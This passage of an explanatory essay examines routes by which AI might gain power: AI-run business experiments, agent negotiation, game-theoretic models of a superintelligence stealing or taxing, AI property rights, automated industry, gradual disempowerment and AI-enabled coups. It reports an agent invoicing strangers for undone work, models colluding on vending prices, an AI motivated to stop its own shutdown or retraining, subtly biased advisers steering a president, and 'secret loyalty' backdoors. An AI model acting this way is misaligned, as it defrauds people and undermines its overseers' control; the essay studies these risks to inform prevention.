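| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent so little. The test was also hard for all three models, since few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours, and the rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers.

Finding customers seems to be a large part of the problem. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working phone app for 24 hours. It made several sound improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for ways to reach users. It gained five users and earned no revenue.

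The same company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the models earned nothing in 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The company immediately cancelled the invoices. This was a crude attempt at the fourth route in the table above, and no one had suggested fraud. Running the seven models cost about $2,800, more than the $2,100 they had started with, so an AI that had to pay for its own computing would have gone broke.

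These experiments lasted days or months and involved small sums, so they are weak evidence of what a much more capable system could earn. They do suggest that even a lot of thinking isn't enough to earn money, since a new business also needs customers who know about it and trust it. Traders in financial and prediction markets depend less on being known and trusted, because they can deal with strangers and learn the results quickly. This may be why the most impressive story of AI profits so far comes from betting on forecasts.

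### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

An AI that works for someone else can still move wealth from one person to another. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

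Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

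The average price was about $20, so each of these gains was roughly an eighth of the price. Someone who bought an item and later resold it would have been about $5 better off with Opus. People whose agents used Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had each model as their agent once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

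An advantage that the losers cannot see is likely to last longer, because they have no reason to switch to a better agent. But this was a small experiment among colleagues selling second-hand goods, which have no standard price. A better negotiator would gain much less when buying something like wheat, because anyone can look up the market price. All the gains also went to people, not to the AI agents. If the same thing happened on a large scale, whoever could afford the best models would slowly become richer at other people's expense.

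### Trade or theft?

An AI much stronger than people could take what it wants, so it may no longer matter whether the law lets it keep its pay. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses simple game theory to analyze when such an AI would steal. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can either buy it or steal it.

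An AI buys goods instead of stealing them if people can punish theft and would actually do so. They will punish it only if that costs them less than tolerating the theft. If an AI can steal $200 million of zinc and punishing it would cost people $1 billion, they won't punish it, so the AI steals the zinc.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to the territory of a rival that takes less. It may therefore do better by *skimming*, which means taking little enough that people stay. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets each year after that, and T what it gets each year by skimming. The AI skims if:

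δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience, or how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 30, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.78 and takes everything at once if δ is lower.

This protection fails when people or assets, such as a zinc mine, cannot move. It also fails if the AIs agree not to compete. Vending Times (2026) reports a simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines and tried to fix prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. Current models are apparently poor at keeping such agreements, at least when each one's score depends only on its own profit, but more capable systems might keep them better.

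If people have nowhere to go, the same formula applies for a different reason. People who lose everything have no motive to produce more, so a patient AI taxes them but leaves them enough that they keep working. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But an AI has reason to be impatient if it expects a rival or its own developers to remove it soon.

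Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and the AI would have to pay in advance for more. This works only if people coordinate to limit production and the AI is willing to wait. It also protects only things that do not exist yet, so an AI that wants land or metal can still take what is already there.

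According to Thompson, the AI takes everything only if people cannot punish it, people cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This assumes that the AI gets less after stealing everything than it would by skimming or taxing. Suppose instead that it replaces people with machines and gets 40 units of zinc a year from them, compared with 30 from taxing people. Theft then yields more in the first year and every later year, so no amount of patience prevents it.

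Thompson replies that even an AI better than people at everything may leave zinc to them, because its computing power has more valuable uses. This is the economic principle of *comparative advantage*, which explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. The principle shows that the AI could gain by trading with existing people, but not that it would leave them the land and energy they need if machines could use those more productively. People's safety in this model therefore depends on their remaining useful.

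Thompson also warns against deliberately building AI systems that care only about the near future. Some researchers favour such systems because they have less reason to seek power, but in this model, a short-sighted AI that already has power treats people worst.

Even the better outcomes leave the AI with outsized wealth. An AI that skims or taxes takes part of what people produce every year and gives nothing in return. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which a patient AI would feed and educate people because healthy workers produce more. The model is an argument against treating catastrophe as certain, and it assumes that the AI is powerful.

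### Would property rights keep the peace?

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have proposed giving AI systems some legal rights as a way to protect humans. They argue that people and an AI with different goals may each have reason to strike first, because people may want to switch off or retrain the AI and the AI may want to stop them. If the AI could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could trade, and each would then have something to lose from a conflict.

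A simple game illustrates the idea. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AI.

| | The AI is peaceful | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People are peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose trade raises the payoff from mutual peace to 6 each. If either side expects the other to be peaceful, it now prefers peace too, because 6 is more than the 4 it would get by attacking. But if it expects an attack, attacking is still better. Trade makes peace possible, but each side still needs a reason to trust the other.

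Legal rights could supply part of that reason. A developer may promise to reward an AI for good behaviour, but the AI has little ground to believe a promise that the developer can freely break. A court that enforced the contract would make the promise more credible. Property would also give people a new way to punish an AI. Thompson's list of possible penalties includes fines and the loss of a deposit paid as a guarantee, and neither is possible if the AI owns nothing.

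The main objection to giving AI systems property rights is that it would remove what now stops them from building up wealth. An AI that could keep and reinvest its earnings might gradually and legally become richer than the people it traded with, and could then spend money on changing the law. The rights would also be hard to take back. Grace imagines AI systems without property or votes arguing persuasively that they are an oppressed minority, and systems that already had money and lawyers could make that argument much more forcefully.

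Giving AI systems rights may also do least to protect people from an AI strong enough to ignore the courts, when they most need protection. Such an AI would keep its contracts only if it gained more from trade than from theft, which again depends on whether people still produce something it wants. An AI that people can still switch off has reason to respect the courts even without property. The proposal therefore has most to offer in between, when an AI could do serious harm but would probably lose an open conflict.

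Letting AI systems own wealth would also create practical difficulties. If an AI makes a thousand copies of itself, lawmakers must decide whether the copies share one bank account or each have their own. Companies might also avoid responsibility by having an AI with its own legal standing sign risky contracts, leaving anyone it harmed to sue a system with no money.

Under a more limited arrangement, a trustee would hold an AI's earnings and spend them only on purposes that people had approved in advance. The AI would have something to gain from cooperating but could not invest freely or buy political influence. However, tighter limits would make the money worth less to the AI, so it would lose less by breaking the agreement.

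## Could AI turn research into industry and physical force?

An AI that can earn money, persuade people and hack computers still depends on people to build and move things. In the last phase of Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI no longer needs people because it has invented technology that lets it overpower its opponents or build on a huge scale without human help. An invention has to pass through several steps before it gives anyone that kind of power, and faster thinking helps with some of these steps much more than others.

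| Step | What usually takes the time | Is thinking the main limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Reading, calculating, designing | Yes |
| Experiment | Waiting for cells, materials or patients to respond | Often not |
| Prototype | Making parts, testing them, correcting faults | Partly |
| Factory | Construction, installing and adjusting machines | Mostly not |
| Deployment | Permits, buyers, training, maintenance | Mostly not |

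### What agents can do without a laboratory

AI has already sped up the first step in some parts of biology. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models designed *binders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and a specialist has usually needed weeks or months for each one.

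Between 22% and 35% of Claude's individual designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. To get ten working binders, a laboratory would have to make about 30 to 45 of Claude's designs, instead of the usual 70 to 100 or so. Better thinking can therefore also reduce the amount of laboratory work, though it did not remove it here. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside companies made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks whatever software designed them. A binder is also only an early stage of a drug, which then has to go through trials in patients.

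Some research can start without new laboratory work because other scientists have already collected the data. If 1,000 AI agents each spent 20 hours searching DNA databases for unknown enzymes, they would do 20,000 hours of searching, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. But a database can at most suggest what a new enzyme does, and someone would still have to make the enzyme and test it to confirm that.

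### A hundred thousand people and one genius

The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to get from idea to weapon, even with von Neumann's help. Grace concludes that anyone who expects an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to build better weapons by itself is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". Grace also suspects that if a few individuals did save the project a lot of time, they were mostly the people who ran it, not the scientists.

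One reply is that AI would supply more than one genius. Li and Bye's estimates imply AI labour equal to at least 140 million full-time workers by the end of 2027, and Grace accepts that a large enough group of AI systems could make great progress together.

Most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, rather than doing physics. A million AI scientists might have finished the design much sooner, and might have found an easier way to make the material, but they could not have built the plants. To replace the whole project, AI would also need machines that can do the physical work.

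### The slowest step sets the pace

Economists call steps like these *weak links*. They complement each other, so doing one very well does not make up for doing another slowly. If a team spends half of a year-long project thinking and the thinking becomes instant, the project still takes six months, so it goes only twice as fast.

More generally, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

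1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, thinking ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times faster, and thinking a thousand times faster makes it only 2.0 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies this reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. The gains are larger than in Amdahl's law because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that remain slow. In Jones's main example, machines initially do half of the research tasks and account for a third of the spending, then become infinitely good at those tasks.

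| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Even infinite intelligence cannot speed up research tenfold until machines take over about half of what people do now. These figures are generous because they rest on the assumption that telescopes and centrifuges improve as much as software does. If AI improves only half of the tasks machines do now and takes over none of those people do, research goes only 1.44 times as fast.

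The results depend on how strongly the tasks limit each other. Jones relies partly on estimates from hundreds of scientific fields, but those come from differences between the people in research teams, not between machines. He also notes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not progressed dramatically faster. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

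Tasks that AI doesn't improve can act as weak links, limiting how much even extreme automation raises total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) imagine AI becoming infinitely productive at every task that someone could do remotely with a computer. They take these tasks to make up about a third of US output, and estimate that total output would rise by less than a fifth.

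Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth vary enormously. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth is close to 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that the model stops being useful. The model's historical data are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

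### Can cheap thinking remove the weak links?

The weak-links argument is less persuasive if faster thinking also reduces the time spent on the slow steps. In the year-long project, suppose the six months that don't involve thinking are six month-long rounds of tests. If far more analysis before each round lets the team learn what it needs from two rounds, the project takes two months instead of six, which makes it six times as fast as it was originally rather than twice as fast. Claude's protein designs are a small example, since a higher success rate means fewer proteins to make.

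Companies would also have strong reasons to work on whatever was holding them back. Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti's estimate of less than a fifth assumes that the rest of the economy produces no more than before. But people can also move to the tasks that machines cannot do. If production consists of 20 equal tasks with five workers each, and machines take over 19 of them, all 100 workers can do the last task, so output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of people. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses this reasoning to argue that a few tasks machines cannot do would not prevent very rapid growth. The argument is weaker if the last task takes years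 to learn, as rewiring old buildings does.

Other economic models also produce explosive growth despite weak links. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere is enough to make simulated growth infinite within six years. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, data from tasks that machines already do help them learn related tasks, and the data do not wear out, so automation eventually spreads to everything. But the model allows for a period in which machines rapidly take over a few industries while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

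As AI produces more research and designs, checking them may also become a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit on growth will be the cost of having people check what AI produces. If AI designs a thousand bridges a day and engineers can properly check only three, a builder who insists on checks can use only three designs a day, while one who skips them can go faster but risks building from designs that are wrong.

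In all these models, the result depends on how much of the work machines eventually take over, and how soon. Neither can be derived from economic theory. For physical work, both depend largely on robots.

### Robots that build robots

An *industrial explosion* would be a period of very rapid growth in which robots build factories and more robots. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill at the research group Forethought, describes three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machinery that can copy itself, and finally uses manufacturing that places individual atoms.

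Even if industry could double every week, natural resources would soon limit its growth. One tonne of machinery that doubled every week would become more than four quadrillion tonnes in a year.

Binder's estimate is slower, at about one doubling a year, but it requires no new technology beyond AI that can do people's cognitive work and control robots. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. If robots did all the labour, these industries together could produce everything they needed, including more robots. Their maximum growth rate would then depend on how long they took to make a second set of everything.

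Binder argues that today's economy grows much more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. So people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Industry reinvests everything | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Industry reinvests half | 20 months |
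| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

The start would be slower because few robots exist that could do the work, and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two.

A robot that could replace a worker would be a very good investment. If it cost $30,000, worked around the clock and replaced labour worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, not counting electricity, repairs and computing. If the robot needed ten hours to do an hour's human work, paying for itself would take more than a year.

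The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes a fully automated economy. Binder says current AI is not close to doing everything people can do. The tables can show how fast such an economy might grow, but not whether robots will soon be able to repair a flooded mine or find the fault in a broken furnace.

### Robots and weapons today

Robot production is still small where it matters most for this argument. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates output in 2025 and how quickly it had been growing.

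| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The rapid growth in humanoid robots is a poor guide to future growth, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Most of these robots can do little useful work.

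If humanoids suddenly became useful, manufacturers would still need factories and parts. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Humanoids also need precise gearboxes for their joints, and the world makes enough of some types for only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

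Ten million robots working day and night would work as many hours as 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, assuming the robots never broke down. Billions of people do physical work, so a year's production of that size would replace only a small part of it. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Changing either of these would make a large difference later on.

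Military force may need far fewer robots, and simpler ones. Because of the war in Ukraine, production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, grew to more than 2 million a year. It began in small workshops rather than factories. A drone doesn't need hands, and it can do its job even if it works only once.

Some weapons already act without a person aiming them. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect incoming missiles and shoot at them automatically. Armed forces are now acquiring more general AI. The AI Futures Project notes that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, although the public knows little about how the military uses these systems.

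As long as commanders control the weapons, they hold the power. Binder thinks automation could give them more of it, because a government that needs few soldiers or taxpayers has less reason to listen to its citizens. An AI would hold the power only if it could direct the weapons and people could not regain control of them. It would also need ammunition, spare parts and electricity. As long as people provide these, they can stop a drone force controlled by an AI by withholding them, but they would lose that defence in a fully automated economy.

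### How quickly would people adopt it?

Even excellent technology gives nobody much power until people use it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the world. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety concerns are a major reason. A tool for detecting sepsis, for example, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

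The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors said they already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

These figures count users, not how much of their work AI does. If 79% of lawyers use AI for 15 minutes of an eight-hour day, it is involved in only about 2.5% of all lawyers' working time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a similar gap for the United States in August 2024, when 40% of adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, and very quickly in mathematics. But mathematicians can adopt a new model in an afternoon, whereas a car factory has to replace machines and retrain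 staff. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers.

Some of those barriers are political. In the United States, some local residents already oppose new data centres because they worry about electricity bills, water and air pollution. An industrial explosion would need far more land and power than data centres, so it would probably meet the same objections in many more places.

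Binder replies that the factories would move to wherever people allowed them, and that places that refused would see their neighbours get rich. Local opposition alone is unlikely to stop a whole industry, but it can delay one. Binder considers a delay of a few years unimportant compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. A few years could still matter a great deal for who ends up with power, because governments would have time to see what automated industry can do and decide who should control it.

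### Destroying takes fewer steps than ruling

Weak links protect people from a sudden industrial takeover, but they also make societies easier to damage. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great harm. His examples are people misusing a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

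If a system has 20 essential parts, a builder with a 95% chance of getting each part right has only a 36% chance of building a working system. An attacker with just a 5% chance of breaking each part has a 64% chance of breaking at least one. Real systems have spare parts and people who repair them, so one failure is rarely a catastrophe. But an attacker may need no factories, customers or permits, and can succeed long before anyone could automate an economy.

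The chance that AI helps cause a disaster should be estimated separately from the chance that it comes to rule, because ruling requires production, energy and enforcement to keep working for years. An AI that wrecked the economy while people still ran the power stations and made the chips would soon lose its own computers. An AI that wants lasting power therefore has a reason to wait until robots can replace those people, but this would not restrain an AI or a human user who did not care about surviving.

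A threat of destruction can bring power even if nobody carries it out. But the threat has to be believable, and an AI's threat is less believable if carrying it out would also shut down the AI.

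## Would people and institutions hand power over without a conflict?

People could give an AI control without being threatened or attacked, because they preferred its decisions to their own. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* uses driving as an example. Once AI drives better than people, human drivers may become rare. If the same happens wherever judgement matters, AI systems will make most decisions, and people will no longer control the future.

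People may delegate even if they would rather not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that replace human managers with AI to avoid losing business to faster rivals. Once AI sets the pace, everyone needs even more AI to keep up. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast predicted that involving humans in important decisions would come to seem irresponsible.

Competition can favour an AI even if it serves its owner badly. If an AI produces a times as much as a human manager but diverts a share d of it to its own ends, the owner still does better with the AI when:

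a(1 − d) > 1

An AI that raises output by 30% and diverts 10% of the total leaves its owner 17% better off. If it produced 200 times the original output and diverted 99%, the owner would still have twice as much as before, but the AI would have 99 times as much as the owner.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *What we're doing here*, asks readers to consider a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. Ministers and chief executives could keep their titles while AI advisers told them what was happening, what their options were and which to choose. Anyone who ignored the advice would tend to lose to rivals who took it.

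The handover may begin while people still do part of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win the work but their output drifts away from human values, the drift will spread even though every team includes a person.

### Why society serves people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this slow loss of human influence *gradual disempowerment*. People control the economy, culture and the state partly by deliberate means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems cannot run without them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that this dependence on people is most of the reason civilisation serves human interests as well as it does.

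| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | AI does the work and makes more of the decisions |
| Culture | People create and spread ideas, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI produces most of the culture and can spread ideas that harm people |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI provides the revenue and does the work, so governments can neglect citizens |

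Losses in one system can cause losses in the others. People who no longer earn wages have less money to spend on newspapers and political campaigns. Politicians may then listen more to AI companies and allow faster automation, so more people lose their wages.

How far this goes depends on how strongly the systems affect each other. If people lose 10% of their influence, and each loss causes a further loss k times as large, the total approaches:

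10% / (1 − k)

The total is 20% if k is 0.5, 50% if k is 0.8, and 100% if k is 0.9. Nobody has measured k, and it may change as the losses grow.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise against it. They might even do so before the technology arrived, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. In the formula, resistance that lowered k from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the total loss from 50% to 20%.

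Resistance seems likely, because many people already oppose data centres. But Jedlička's argument gives more reason to expect conflict over a handover than to expect people to win it.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks people would keep their economic power even if nobody needed their labour, because the income from AI's work would go to human owners. Those owners could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned.

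Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces the rules. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, all would be in the pensioner's position.

The usual answer is that politics would protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form of company through which AI agents would act, accepts that AI may control much of the economy but says that people will still be able to vote and regulate it. Kulveit compares this sort of answer to a shell game, because experts on one system tend to assume that another will solve the problem. An economist may trust the state to share out the income, while a political scientist trusts citizens' economic strength to keep the state accountable.

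One reader of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asked why modern economies already support so many people who take no part in them. Others answered that workers care about relatives who don't work, and that rulers provide what serves their own interests. A government that needs skilled workers pays for schools and roads, while one funded by gold mined near its ports can do without schools and roads. So the support that non-workers get today may depend partly on their ties to people whose work is still needed.

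Davidson also expects people with money to keep control of culture, since they decide what to watch and read. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want. He gives the example of anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have very little money but influence political opinion among far richer Americans.

Another commenter doubted that AI systems would win this contest just by producing more. People's attention is limited, so groups that favour human control might need to fund only 1% of AI-made content to match the appeal of the other 99%. This is plausible for entertainment and political argument, which people choose for themselves. It is less reassuring for AI advisers, because someone who gets most of their information from one AI may never see the content those groups fund.

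Davidson's best argument is that the few dozen people who lead the most important governments and AI companies could keep their power if AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what they want. They could ask it whether they are about to lose power and agree among themselves to prevent it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

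The replies give reasons why leaders might give up power anyway. Leaders already often listen to bad advisers. A president's AI might serve the government as an institution and leave the president to approve its decisions. Or leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the others to do the same.

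These replies show that the leaders could fail, but not that they probably would. Davidson's case is much less comforting for everyone else, because it relies on a small group keeping power that most people have lost.

Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because humans can be selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might govern better. That would make the outcome less worrying, but AI systems would still have outsized power.

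### Did kings lose power peacefully?

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show how someone can keep formal authority after losing real power. The country's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, has roots in the thirteenth century, when the king had a great deal of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in taxation.

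As one commenter pointed out, kings fought to keep this power. Charles I was executed after he tried to overrule Parliament, and James II was deposed when he tried again. France then executed Louis XVI. Later British kings, knowing what had happened to kings who refused, gave up most of their remaining powers when Parliament asked.

The commenter thinks the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. But the example also supports part of Kulveit's argument. Medieval kings depended on powerful nobles, who accepted a king partly because the royal court settled their disputes. Rulers can lose their power while keeping their titles if the people they depend on stop cooperating.

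### When does delegation become loss of control?

People delegate decisions to software all the time without losing power. A navigation app has far better information about the roads than the driver, who still chooses the destination. AI Impacts therefore rates the argument from delegation as suggestive but not valid as stated. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also say people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

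The navigation app is harmless partly because the driver can tell whether it worked and can ignore it next time. With more important decisions, people may be unable to do either.

| | People can undo the decision | People cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can judge it** | An app chooses a route | An agent deletes the only copy of a file |
| **People cannot judge it** | An AI invests for a pension fund that can still dismiss it | An AI designs its successor, and nobody else can keep essential services running |

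*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Ordinary delegation does not meet this condition, because people can still change the system's goals or revoke its authority.

Cotra illustrates how hard it is to judge whom to trust with the example of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run it, and many adults want the job. He cannot learn from interviews and trial periods which of them care about his interests, because a clever fraud can do well in both.

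People choosing an AI have one advantage over this child. They can test copies of the AI and have rival systems check its work. But the child will grow up and be able to judge his managers, while people may fall further behind AI each year.

People can lose the ability to undo a decision even if the law never changes. If AI had run a country's electricity grid for 20 years, ministers might still have the legal power to order engineers to switch the AI off. But if the engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand had retired, the order would cut off the power. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people could lose skills such as critical thinking and decision-making in this way, until it no longer made sense to rely on them.

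Some precautions are simple. The country could keep a team of engineers in practice by having them run part of the grid every month. A hospital could have its doctors diagnose one patient in 20 without AI. But these cost money every year, and a company under competitive pressure may drop them long before it needs them.

### How much have people delegated so far?

Delegation has gone furthest in software, where AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Mathematicians have also adopted AI quickly. Evidence about delegating management to AI comes mostly from small experiments, such as Andon Labs' café in Stockholm.

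People's use of AI does not prove that it does the work better. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes an early METR trial in which software developers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI. Cotra did not expect that result to last, and the models have improved greatly since.

Widespread use also doesn't show that AI decides what the work is for. A programmer who asks an agent for a new feature can reject the result, and a mathematician can check a proof. Most users could return to older methods, though they would work more slowly.

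Delegating the work of making AI safe is riskier. According to Cotra, the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve relying more on AI systems as those systems improve. Checking everything the systems do slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they give the systems an opportunity to take over.

### What if rulers no longer need other people?

AI could also concentrate power in a few people. Rulers and owners have always needed others to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and workers can strike. An AI workforce could replace all of these people.

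In the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, Rose Hadshar notes that running Amazon takes 1.5 million people. Leaders of organisations that large have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable, but a small group with enough AI workers would not need to.

The need for accomplices also makes coups risky. If each accomplice has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that n of them all keep quiet is:

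0.95^n

A coup plot with 100 accomplices has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, compared with 77% for a plot with five. Real plotters choose people they trust, and they also need other forces not to intervene. Even so, automation would remove much of the obstacle created by needing many accomplices.

Hadshar describes several ways someone could use military AI in a coup. A head of state could have the systems trained to obey him or her rather than the law. Developers could give them a *secret loyalty*, so that they behaved normally until the right moment and perhaps passed the loyalty on to later models they helped to build. A group with far better hackers could take over or disable the systems. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but those democracies have always relied on human soldiers.

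A small group might gain power without a coup. In one of Hadshar's fictional scenarios, an AI company called Apex supplies the AI advisers for a US government council. When the president tries to block a merger that would make Apex more powerful, the advisers forecast economic collapse if it fails. The advisers are subtly biased in Apex's favour, but weaker models cannot detect this. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger is in the national interest, so hardly anyone objects.

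Wealth could have a similar effect. *Intelligence Curse* argues that states and companies will have no incentive to care about ordinary people once they no longer need people's labor. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that people who start with little would find it harder to rise, so today's inequalities of power could become permanent. A government run by AI could also preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator died.

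However, a ruler who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. One reader of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use other people to control the AI. Hadshar notes that fear of this might deter some plotters.

Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power is far from certain. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Most powerful people would lose from a takeover by someone else, so they have reason to prevent one. They could insist that military AI follow the law, have independent experts look for secret loyalties in AI systems, and give several institutions access to the best models. Requiring several people to approve any major military action would also restore some of the protection that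 a human army provides.

### Who controls the AI companies now?

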